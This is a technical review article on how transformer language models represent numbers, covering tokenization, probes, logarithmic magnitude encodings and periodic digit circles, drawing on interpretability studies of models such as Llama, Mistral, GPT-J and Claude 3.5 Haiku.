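# Redundant and Approximate Number Encodings in Transformer Language Models

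## The question, and how a transformer handles a number

A language model's number encoding is the pattern in which its internal vectors represent the value of a number. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and update the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The design has no dedicated place for the value of a number such as 36. The model learns any information it holds about the size of 36 or its last digit during training, and researchers have to look for that information in the vectors.

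The number representations that researchers find inside a transformer are often rough, although its answers are often exact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. When the model correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, one internal signal indicates only that the sum is near 92, and another only that it ends in 5. Neither signal is enough alone, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Lindsey and colleagues found these signals in a simplified stand-in for the model, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer their cases as existence proofs, which show that a model can work this way but not how commonly models do.

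One general explanation of such results consists of three claims:

- A model holds a number in several approximate encodings at once, and together these fix the exact value (the encodings claim).
- Larger models hold more of these encodings, or better ones (the scale claim).
- Training produces the encodings, because a model that has them predicts text better (the training claim).

No single paper argues for all three claims, and each could be true or false independently of the others. A small model might have the same encodings as a large one, at the same quality, and the large one might add better only because it combines them better or has memorised more sums. In that case, the encodings claim would be true but the scale claim would not. Encodings might also improve with size and still be a by-product of how people write numbers, with no benefit that training rewards.

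A model encodes a number redundantly if it holds more information about the number than is needed to recover it, so that some can be lost or wrong without changing the result. The two signals in 36 + 59 are not redundant in this sense, because the sum cannot be determined without both. Evidence that a model combines two encodings is therefore not by itself evidence of redundancy.

The puzzle is sharpest when a model answers without a chain of thought. It then has to do the whole calculation inside its vectors, whereas with a chain of thought it could write out long addition digit by digit.

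### From digits to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and the recent open GPT models have a separate token for each number of one, two or three digits. The number 365 is therefore three tokens in a Qwen model and one in a newer Llama model. The older GPT-2 tokenizer is less regular. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) notes that it has single tokens for the integers from 0 to 361 when a space precedes them, but splits 362 into "36" and "2".

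A tokenizer that splits numbers into chunks can start from the left or the right. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) documents, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45", and 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7". The token "123" stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second, and the model cannot determine which until it has processed the remaining digits. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas to numbers to force GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to group digits from the right, as people do, which greatly improved the models' arithmetic. The gap between the two directions was smaller in larger models, and they suggest that larger models may be better at overriding an awkward tokenization. This matters for the scale claim because arithmetic can improve with model size for reasons other than sharper encodings.

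### The residual stream, the layers and the answer

The model starts by looking up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token. This vector is the beginning of the residual stream: the vector a transformer keeps for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with the normalisation steps left out, layer ℓ computes

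h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream and Attn and MLP are the two parts of the layer. Because each part only adds, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. An encoding from an early layer stays available to later ones unless something cancels it, and several layers can each contribute partial evidence for the same answer.

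Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In "36+59=", the model has to predict the answer at the equals sign, but the operands are at earlier positions. Attention brings information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, and MLP layers there can turn it into information about the sum.

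After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the equals sign with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score s. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

The margin is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. With a margin of m, the correct token is exp(m) times as probable as its closest rival. If the software always picks the most probable token, any positive margin gives the right answer, and errors in the vectors that leave the margin positive have no effect on the output. This is why exact answers do not require exact internals. Margins can be wide in simple tasks. When Distil-GPT2, a small six-layer model, continues a run of consecutive numbers, Teplica found that the log-probability of the correct number often exceeded that of a random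 wrong number by as much as 20, a ratio of almost 500 million to one. (The best wrong number comes closer than a random one, so the margin proper is smaller.)

Long answers take several rounds to produce. A model with single-digit tokens must write the 9 of 95 before the 5, but the tens digit is 9 rather than 8 only because 6 + 9 carries a one. The model therefore needs some information about the last digit before it writes the first.

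The residual stream also has a fixed width and has to carry everything else about the text. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, at the price of some interference between them. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Suppose the stream is a sum of features, h = Σⱼ α(j)φ(j), where each φ is a direction of length one and α its strength. Reading feature i by taking the dot product with its direction gives

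φ(i)·h = α(i) + Σ over j≠i of α(j) φ(i)·φ(j)

The last term is the interference. It stays small when the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. In a number encoding it acts as noise, and enough of it could make a value of 92 look like 93. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are consistent with the hypothesis, but they can also appear when there are no more features than neurons.

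### Reading a value, and testing whether the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity, such as a number's value, from a model's internal vectors. The researcher runs the model on many prompts where the quantity is known, records the vector at one layer and position, fits a simple function from vector to quantity, and tests the function on fresh prompts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applied a linear probe to a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the position where the answer was due, the probe could read the last digit of each operand but could hardly read the last digit of the sum.

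A finding of "little trace" may reflect the probe used rather than how much numerical information the vector holds. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the earlier chunks of a long number from the vector at its last token. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, reached about 50% accuracy at best. A probe built from sine waves, to suit encodings that repeat at regular intervals, recovered the immediately preceding chunk with 99% accuracy.

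High scores can mislead as well, because a flexible probe may compute the quantity from other information in the vector. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work had largely taken this use for granted. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

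Answering that requires a causal intervention, which means changing an internal vector and observing the output. Lindsey and colleagues did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the internal signal for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" with the signal for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as addition requires, which is good evidence that the signal helps determine the output.

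A number can be readable from a model's internal vectors yet have little effect on a particular output. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) splits the vector that carries an arithmetic answer into two parts and transplants each from one calculation into another. One part, called L, is organised by the value of the answer, so the answer can be read from it. But when L alone was transplanted, the model wrote the first digit of the transplanted answer with a probability of only 14.0%, against 94.7% for the other part. According to the paper, L steers the digit after the first. An experimenter who tested only the first digit would therefore have concluded that the model barely uses L.

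Redundancy creates a similar trap. A common test of use removes from the vector h whatever lies along a probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then does worse, the information mattered. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have ignored the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere, and Barez and colleagues warn that the test cannot distinguish these cases. The less a model is affected by removing individual encodings, the more those encodings look either useless or redundant, and only removing several together can show which.

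An early statement of the redundancy idea appears in Teplica's August 2023 report on a student project at XLab, the University of Chicago's existential risk laboratory. Teplica listed reasons why transformers might favour periodic encodings, in which the vector goes round a circle and returns to its start every T numbers. Such encodings are compact, suit the operations that a transformer performs, and are "easily made redundant". Redundancy would protect a network against dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of it. Teplica offered this as a plausible advantage but did not test it for the encodings. Teplica did test redundancy among six attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that Distil-GPT2 relies on for counting. If two heads duplicate each other, disabling both should reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from disabling each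 alone. For most pairs the loss was close to the sum, which suggested low redundancy, contrary to Teplica's expectation. But heads mostly move information, and a single head can carry several encodings of one number, so the result is weak evidence about whether the encodings themselves are redundant.

### Three meanings of precision

The word "precision" has three meanings in this literature, and arguments about scale go wrong when they mix them.

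In computing, precision is the number of bits used to store each entry of a vector. Standard 16-bit half precision, for instance, can store every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, but not every larger one. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) studies precision in this sense, and the choice of format affects arithmetic. A model using half precision can still handle numbers above 2,048, because it can spread a value over thousands of entries.

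The resolution of an encoding is the smallest difference between two numbers that it can reliably represent, given its noise. The signal for "near 92" has a resolution of several units. If this imprecision comes from interference or from what the model learned, using more bits would not reduce it.

Finally, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model can have high accuracy even when each of its encodings is coarse, as 36 + 59 illustrates. It can also have low accuracy when the correct value can be read from its activations. Štefánik and colleagues report division problems on which only 5.9% of answers were correct, yet in 94.4% of the wrong cases a probe at some layer extracted the correct result. This is a lenient measure, because success at any one layer counts and a probe trained on correct quotients may do part of the division itself. On their addition problems, every answer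 was correct, but the probes failed to find the sum in 1.4% of cases.

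## Encodings of rough magnitude

In a magnitude encoding, the vector moves steadily along a line or curve as the number grows. The encoding is approximate over a given range if its resolution there is too coarse to separate neighbouring whole numbers. An encoding can be exact for small numbers and approximate for large ones, depending on how it spaces them.

### Equal steps and shrinking steps

Suppose an encoding places the number n at position f(n) on a line, and noise shifts that position by a typical amount σ (its standard deviation). Near n, one unit of number takes up a length f′(n) of the line, the slope of f. The noise therefore causes a typical error in the number of

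Δn ≈ σ / f′(n)

A linear encoding, f(n) = an, takes equal steps. Its slope is a everywhere, so the error is σ/a at 50 and also at 5,000. A logarithmic encoding, f(n) = log₁₀ n, takes an equal step for every multiplication by ten, so 10 and 100 are as far apart as 1,000 and 10,000. Its slope is 1/(n ln 10), which shrinks as n grows, and the error becomes

Δn ≈ σ n ln 10 ≈ 2.3 σn

With σ = 0.01, this is always 2.3% of the number, or about 1.2 at 50 and 115 at 5,000. Psychologists call this pattern Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person notices between two stimuli is proportional to their size.

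If the noise follows a normal distribution, and one rounds the value to the nearest whole number, the chance of recovering the right number falls quickly:

| Number | Typical error | Chance that rounding recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 500 | 12 | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 115 | 0.35% |

A linear encoding avoids this growth but requires noise that is very small relative to its length. To recover the right whole number 95% of the time, the typical error must be no more than about a quarter of a unit. That is about one four-hundredth of the line's length for the numbers from 0 to 99, and about one forty-thousandth for 0 to 9,999.

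### Which spacing do models have?

Wallace and colleagues had found some numerical values encoded in word embeddings by 2019. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for such values in the residual streams of Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral-7B. They gave the models addition problems with operands of two to ten digits and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the operands.

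The word "linearly" in Zhu and colleagues' title refers to linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries. That sum can follow n or any function of n. They trained all their probes to predict log₂ n, because the raw values covered too wide a range for stable regression. Their result therefore shows that the logarithm of a number is close to a weighted sum of the entries, but not that the model spaces numbers equally.

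The probes had a very high R², the share of the variation in log₂ n that a probe accounts for, but at every layer fewer than half of their values were within 1% of the true number. Both can be true because the operands covered nine orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation from the design, a probe with a typical error of 10% would still have an R² above 0.999, and 10% of a seven-digit number is at least 100,000. A high R² over a wide range is therefore weak evidence of precision. More flexible probes with a nonlinear layer did no better.

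In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing between number representations. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, had six models copy each number in a short prompt, and recorded the vector just before the answer. They then projected the vectors onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values to find the direction that best matches them.

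AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the gaps between successive groups on each line and fitted a factor β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. A linear encoding would give β = 10, since each power of ten is ten times the last, and a logarithmic encoding would give β = 1. With PCA, β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, so every model's encoding was close to logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, β ranged from 1.15 to about 15. They attribute the difference to PLS stretching the line to fit its target values, and conclude that supervised linear probes can hide the compression.

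A weakness of the experiment is that groups around successive powers of ten also differ in their number of digits, so a signal for length alone would look logarithmic. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random letter strings matched to the numbers in length. In all six models, the line explained less of the variation for letters than for numbers, which suggests that numbers have some structure of their own. But in Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings had nearly the same β as the numbers (0.53 against 0.54) and were almost as well ordered along the line. The results were also uneven, and in Llama 3.1 8B the PCA line ordered the numbers only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect order.

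*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) is a preregistered study that compared the effects of a number's size and its digit count. Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in simple sentences, ran them through instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the distance between the vectors for every pair of numbers. In the upper half of the layers, the difference between two numbers' logarithms always predicted this distance better than the plain difference did. At the best Llama layers, the logarithmic difference explained 83–88% of the variation in distances, while the plain difference explained 14–32%. When Cacioli divided the variation between log-magnitude and digit count, log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% and digit count for 8–15%.

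Cacioli argues that one smooth curve reconciles the earlier findings. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can succeed there even though the whole curve bends. The argument is mathematically sound, but the earlier findings conflicted less than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets fitted better than logarithmic ones, but they used only logarithmic targets.

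A single smooth curve also fits some of the evidence badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied PCA to the output of the first layer of GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. The first principal component was roughly linear in the number from 0 to 99, whereas a logarithmic curve would place 10 about halfway between 1 and 99. When they extended the range to 360, the component jumped sharply at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Cacioli's results come from later layers of other models, so both findings may be right, but the curve's shape seems to depend on the model, layer and range.

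Magnitude isn't confined to a single direction either. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined individual neurons in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found strongly magnitude-tuned neurons in every one. Some respond more strongly as the number grows, while others have a bell-shaped response that peaks at a particular number. A search for neurons whose activation correlates linearly with the number finds only the first kind. The mix of the two kinds differs between model families.

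Cacioli's design could not have detected finer structure alongside the curve. Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted poorly, which never happened. Sixteen of the 26 numbers also end in zero, so the last digit varies little. The study supports a logarithmic component in these models' vectors but does not establish what else the vectors contain.

### From test prompts to scientific papers

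Most of these measurements use short, uniform prompts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes both on such prompts and on numbers in the running text of arXiv papers. They used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and, like Zhu and colleagues, had the probes predict log₂ n.

On artificial questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, a probe on Mistral-7B reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of 2.3%, almost exactly the noise of 0.01 in the worked example. On the arXiv text, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%, or about 10 for a value of 50 and about 950 for a value of 5,000. Yuchi and colleagues say the lower error was possible only because the probes had overfitted to a specific prompt format. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² = 0.56), and one trained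 on scientific notation did even worse on ordinary decimals (R² = 0.34).

The weak fit on real text may understate how precisely the model encodes numbers. Numbers in papers serve many roles, such as measurements, years and section labels. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that a model might represent these roles in different subspaces, which a single linear probe could not cover. The 19% error is therefore better understood as the precision of one fixed direction across many contexts. A later layer that used one fixed direction would still face the same error.

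They also asked the models to compare numbers across notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The seven open models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier trained on the vector at the end of the same kind of question identified the larger number in 94–99% of cases, so the vector contained information that the models mostly failed to express.

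Part of this gap has little to do with numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently because the answer in the prompt's worked example was also the second number. Adding more examples improved every model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the classifier's objective raised it to 95%, with gains in six of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the training changed both the vectors and the written answers, and the researchers did not change the magnitude signal while a model was answering, so the evidence for a causal link is indirect.

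The comparison task also shows the limits of rough magnitudes. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the probe's values for two numbers within about 15% of each other, the result was no better than chance. The classifier on the final vector did better, and much better in four of the seven models. Those models seem to compare the numbers using something more precise than the magnitudes the probes recover.

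### Errors that look like noise

If a model compares two numbers by their positions on a noisy line, it should make most of its errors when the numbers are close. If the line is logarithmic, its errors should depend on the ratio between them. Cacioli tested this with questions such as whether "three dozen" is larger than "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20% to distinguish two quantities reliably. This is within the range reported for people, but the estimate has a wide margin of error (4–36%). Mistral had much the same logarithmic geometry, but its errors followed the absolute difference more closely than the ratio.

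It is tempting to infer a rough internal number line from such error patterns. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a reason for caution. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families to compare quantities with units, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on the sign of

M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

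where r is the written number and s the size of its unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, M is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. As a noisy number line would predict, accuracy was high when M was far from zero and dropped sharply near it.

These errors were systematic, whereas noise should make them random. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, would prefer one answer over the other when comparing metric lengths. Among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, M explained only 2% of the variation, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the cues conflict, since 110 is the larger number and the metre is the larger unit. Such cues tend to cancel out near the boundary, so a model that weighs them makes errors there even if it represents each number precisely.

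Sasaki and colleagues then transplanted parts of the vector from one question into another. The answer changed as predicted more often when they replaced the parts matched to the differences in numbers and units than when they replaced the parts matched to the two converted lengths. The parts were large, 1,024 dimensions in total, so this result doesn't isolate a simple line for either difference. But it supports the view that these models rely more on separate comparisons of numbers and units than on an exact conversion to a common scale. Poor accuracy on close comparisons therefore doesn't measure an encoding's resolution.

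### Can rough magnitude give exact sums?

Suppose a model encoded 36 and 59 only as positions on a logarithmic line, with noise of 0.01. The typical errors would be about 0.8 and 1.4. If the errors are independent and the addition adds no noise, the sum would have a typical error of about 1.6, and rounding it would give 95 only a quarter of the time. The model would also have to undo the logarithm before adding, because log a + log b is the logarithm of the product.

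Averaging more copies of the same magnitude would reduce the error only slowly. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent copies, so reducing an error of 115 at 5,000 to a quarter of a unit would take about 200,000 copies. If several approximate encodings together determine an exact value, as in the encodings claim, they need to carry different information about the number.

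Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how much a smooth encoding contributes to sums of two numbers below 100. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the first number changed, replaced the vector at that number with a reconstruction of the original number's vector, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The original vector itself raised the score by 8.34. A reconstruction from a polynomial, which is a smooth curve in the number, raised it by 3.09. One from a line and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, which also encode the last digit, raised it by 7.21. A smooth curve therefore captures some of what GPT-J uses for addition, but well under half.

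The circles without the line did almost as well as the combination (6.83), but a circle of period 100 goes round only once between 0 and 99, so it also conveys rough size, and GPT-J may still be using magnitude. Other tasks give clearer evidence. When the task was to divide the number by 5 and drop the remainder, the smooth curve recovered 4.55 of a possible 5.48, as much as the line and circles together. The answer changes only once every five numbers, so a small error in the number often leaves it unchanged.

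Interventions on the magnitude direction have large but imprecise effects. Zhu and colleagues added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Mistral-7B at six middle layers while it solved four-digit additions. The answer became larger in 73% of cases, well above the rate for a control intervention. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. The direction therefore influences the size of the answer, but the test counted any larger number as a success, so it doesn't show that the model obtains an exact sum from this direction.

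Another experiment suggests that Mistral-7B adds using the individual digit rather than the running value that a probe can read. The model has a token for each digit, and at the third digit of 9999 a probe can read the value so far, 999. Zhu and colleagues transplanted the vector from that position into the same position of 5678. If the model used the running value, the sum should have changed by thousands. Instead, the model answered as if the number were 5698, with only the third digit changed.

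Cacioli found a similar mismatch between structure and use in approximate comparisons. Moving the vector along the magnitude direction at an early layer of Llama shifted the probability of the model's choice by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At a later layer, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. Cacioli found the magnitude direction by fitting a probe to 26 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many directions fit so few points perfectly, so another one might have had more effect at the later layer.

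In a larger model, exact answers depend on far more than one direction. *Beyond the Readout* searched Gemma4-12B for the smallest part of the vector that controls a complete two-digit answer. Swapping 22 learned directions between calculations made the model write the other calculation's full answer in 69–86% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem was text or an image. The smaller sets it tested kept less of the effect. The 11 most periodic directions alone recovered only 23% of the effect in Gemma4-12B, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

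The imprecision therefore seems to come more from the magnitude encoding and the probes used to read it than from the vectors as a whole. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other types of probes recovered the model's output from the deeper layers with high accuracy. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a sine-wave probe to recover numbers from the input embeddings of several open models with near-perfect accuracy.

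## Periodic encodings of digits and remainders

A periodic encoding represents a number's remainder rather than its size. With a period of T, it places the number n on a circle at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Adding 1 to a number moves its point 360/T degrees around the circle, so the point returns to its starting position after T steps. Two numbers share a point exactly when they leave the same remainder after division by T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for T = 2 it separates odd numbers from even ones. Inside a model, the point's two coordinates are the components of the residual stream vector along two directions, and one vector can encode points on several circles by using different directions for each.

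Four periods come up repeatedly in research on language models. The number 47 has these positions on their circles:

| Period T | Remainder of 47 | Angle | Point | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | every odd number |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, …, 97 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 17, 27, …, 97 |
| 100 | 47 | 169° | (−0.98, 0.19) | only 47 |

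Even the circle of period 100 cannot tell 47 from 147.

### Why short periods protect the last digit

On a circle of radius one, a step of one number covers a distance of 2π/T. The error formula for magnitude encodings therefore applies here too, with 2π/T as the slope:

Δn ≈ σT / 2π

With noise of σ = 0.1, the typical error is 0.16 for T = 10 and 1.6 for T = 100. If the noise is normally distributed, choosing the nearest point on the circle of period 10 gives the right last digit 99.8% of the time. On the circle of period 100, the same method gives the right number, and therefore the right last digit, only 25% of the time.

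A short period leaves the number ambiguous, but a longer one can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the circle of period 10 indicates a last digit of 7. One can then pick the number ending in 7 that is closest to the reading from the circle of period 100. This choice fails only if that reading is off by more than 5, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Together the two circles recover the number 99.7% of the time.

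### Fixing a number from its remainders

Several remainders can determine a number that none of them determines alone. According to the Chinese remainder theorem, if two divisors have no common factor, each possible pair of remainders belongs to exactly one number from 0 up to their product minus one. The divisors 2 and 5 give ten pairs for the ten digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
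|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder for 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder for 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The number 47 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so its last digit must be 7, the only digit with both properties. These two remainders contain no redundancy because every possible pair belongs to some digit. An error in either remainder therefore gives a different digit and can't be detected from the pair.

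Remainders add less information when their divisors share a factor. The remainder for 10 already determines the remainders for 2 and 5, so circles of period 2, 5 and 10 together determine only the last digit. They represent 47 and 57 identically even without noise, so a model needs another encoding for the tens digit.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on educational web text and fitted linear probes to its embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes did best on remainders for the divisors of 10, the base in which the numbers are written, scoring 96 for 2, 64 for 5 and 85 for 10. They scored 35 for 4 and stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. A model could in principle identify every number from 0 to 104 by its remainders for 3, 5 and 7, with no information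 about size, but language models don't seem to do this.

### Errors on multiples of ten

Models' addition errors also suggest that they represent numbers in base ten. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with answers below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers differed from the right one by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last. They say a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834 when the correct answer is 833.

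Levy and Geva argue that a single noisy magnitude would produce a different pattern of errors. If a model added values on a number line and converted the result to a token at the end, its answers would form a bell curve around the right one, and 834 would be a more common mistake than 823. The pattern can't come from the tokenizer, because Llama 3 writes each of these answers as a single token. The errors might still arise in the calculation rather than in the encoding of the inputs, but a calculation that is off by exactly 100 must treat the hundreds separately from the rest.

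They found a similar pattern when Llama 3 8B compared two numbers that differed in only one digit. The model was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If it represented numbers on a noisy number line, it should have detected a difference in the hundreds much more easily than one in the units. This seems to conflict with Cacioli's finding that a Llama model compares quantities more accurately when their ratio is larger. Cacioli's questions included quantities written in words, and a model may compare digit by digit only when both numbers appear as digits.

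The error pattern also appears in sums of just two numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, report that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always multiples of 10, as were 93% of errors for GPT-J, 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 73% for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum of two numbers below 100, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. They suspected the model was failing to carry, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

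Circles predict such errors. Suppose a model scores each candidate n by how well it matches the position of the true answer m on every circle:

S(n) = Σ over T of cos(2π(n − m)/T)

With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a true answer of 47, the scores are:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| 47 | 4.00 |
| 37 or 57 | 3.81 |
| 46 or 48 | 1.12 |
| 42 or 52 | −0.05 |

Answers that are off by 10 score closest to the correct one, so moderate noise is most likely to produce one of them. If the model also has a circle of period 1,000, an error of 100 lowers the score by about as little as an error of 10. Real models may not weight the circles equally, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model's wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

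### Reading and editing digit circles

To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva trained a separate circular probe for each digit of a number. The probe maps the vector h to a point on a circle and converts the point's angle into a digit:

digit ≈ (10/2π) × angle of Ph

where P is a learned matrix with two rows. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. At Mistral's best layer they made no errors. This is notable because Mistral has one token per digit, and the probes used only the vector at the last digit.

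The same method mostly failed for digits in other bases, where accuracy rarely exceeded 20%. This control suggests that the probes weren't flexible enough to compute arbitrary digits themselves. When Levy and Geva put the whole value on one circle of period 2,000, fewer than 1% of the readings were right. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.003 apart, compared with 0.62 for neighbouring digits on a circle of period 10. The low score is therefore due to the long circle's poor resolution and doesn't show that the vector lacks the information.

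Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at an early layer, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. This edit to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Edits along a linear probe's direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

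The result shows that the circles influence the output, but the edit was strong. Levy and Geva multiplied the flipped part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, in case other encodings of the same number outweighed it. Given the low exact rate, the model may have such encodings, or it may have already copied some information about the number elsewhere before the edited layer.

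### Long and short waves in the answer

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and the model reached 99.7% accuracy. To examine how each layer contributes to the scores of possible answers, they applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each.

For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers, while an attention layer contributed waves with periods of 5 and 10. Other layers, mostly MLPs, raised the scores of all numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves was enough to pick out 108.

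The long waves can't pick out the exact number alone because they are almost flat at the top. Moving one number away from the peak lowers the height of a wave of period 520 by less than 0.01%, while the same move takes a wave of period 2 from its top to its bottom. The long wave only has to be high near the right number, so its peak can be several numbers off without changing the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out the waves with periods longer than about 10, or those with periods of about 10 and shorter, from the outputs of the layers. Accuracy on new sums changed as follows:

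| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, the model usually kept the correct last digit but missed by 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the MLPs, and it missed by less than 6 without short waves in attention. In both rows, removing the waves from attention and MLPs together hurt performance more than the two separate losses combined, which would make sense if each could partly compensate for the other.

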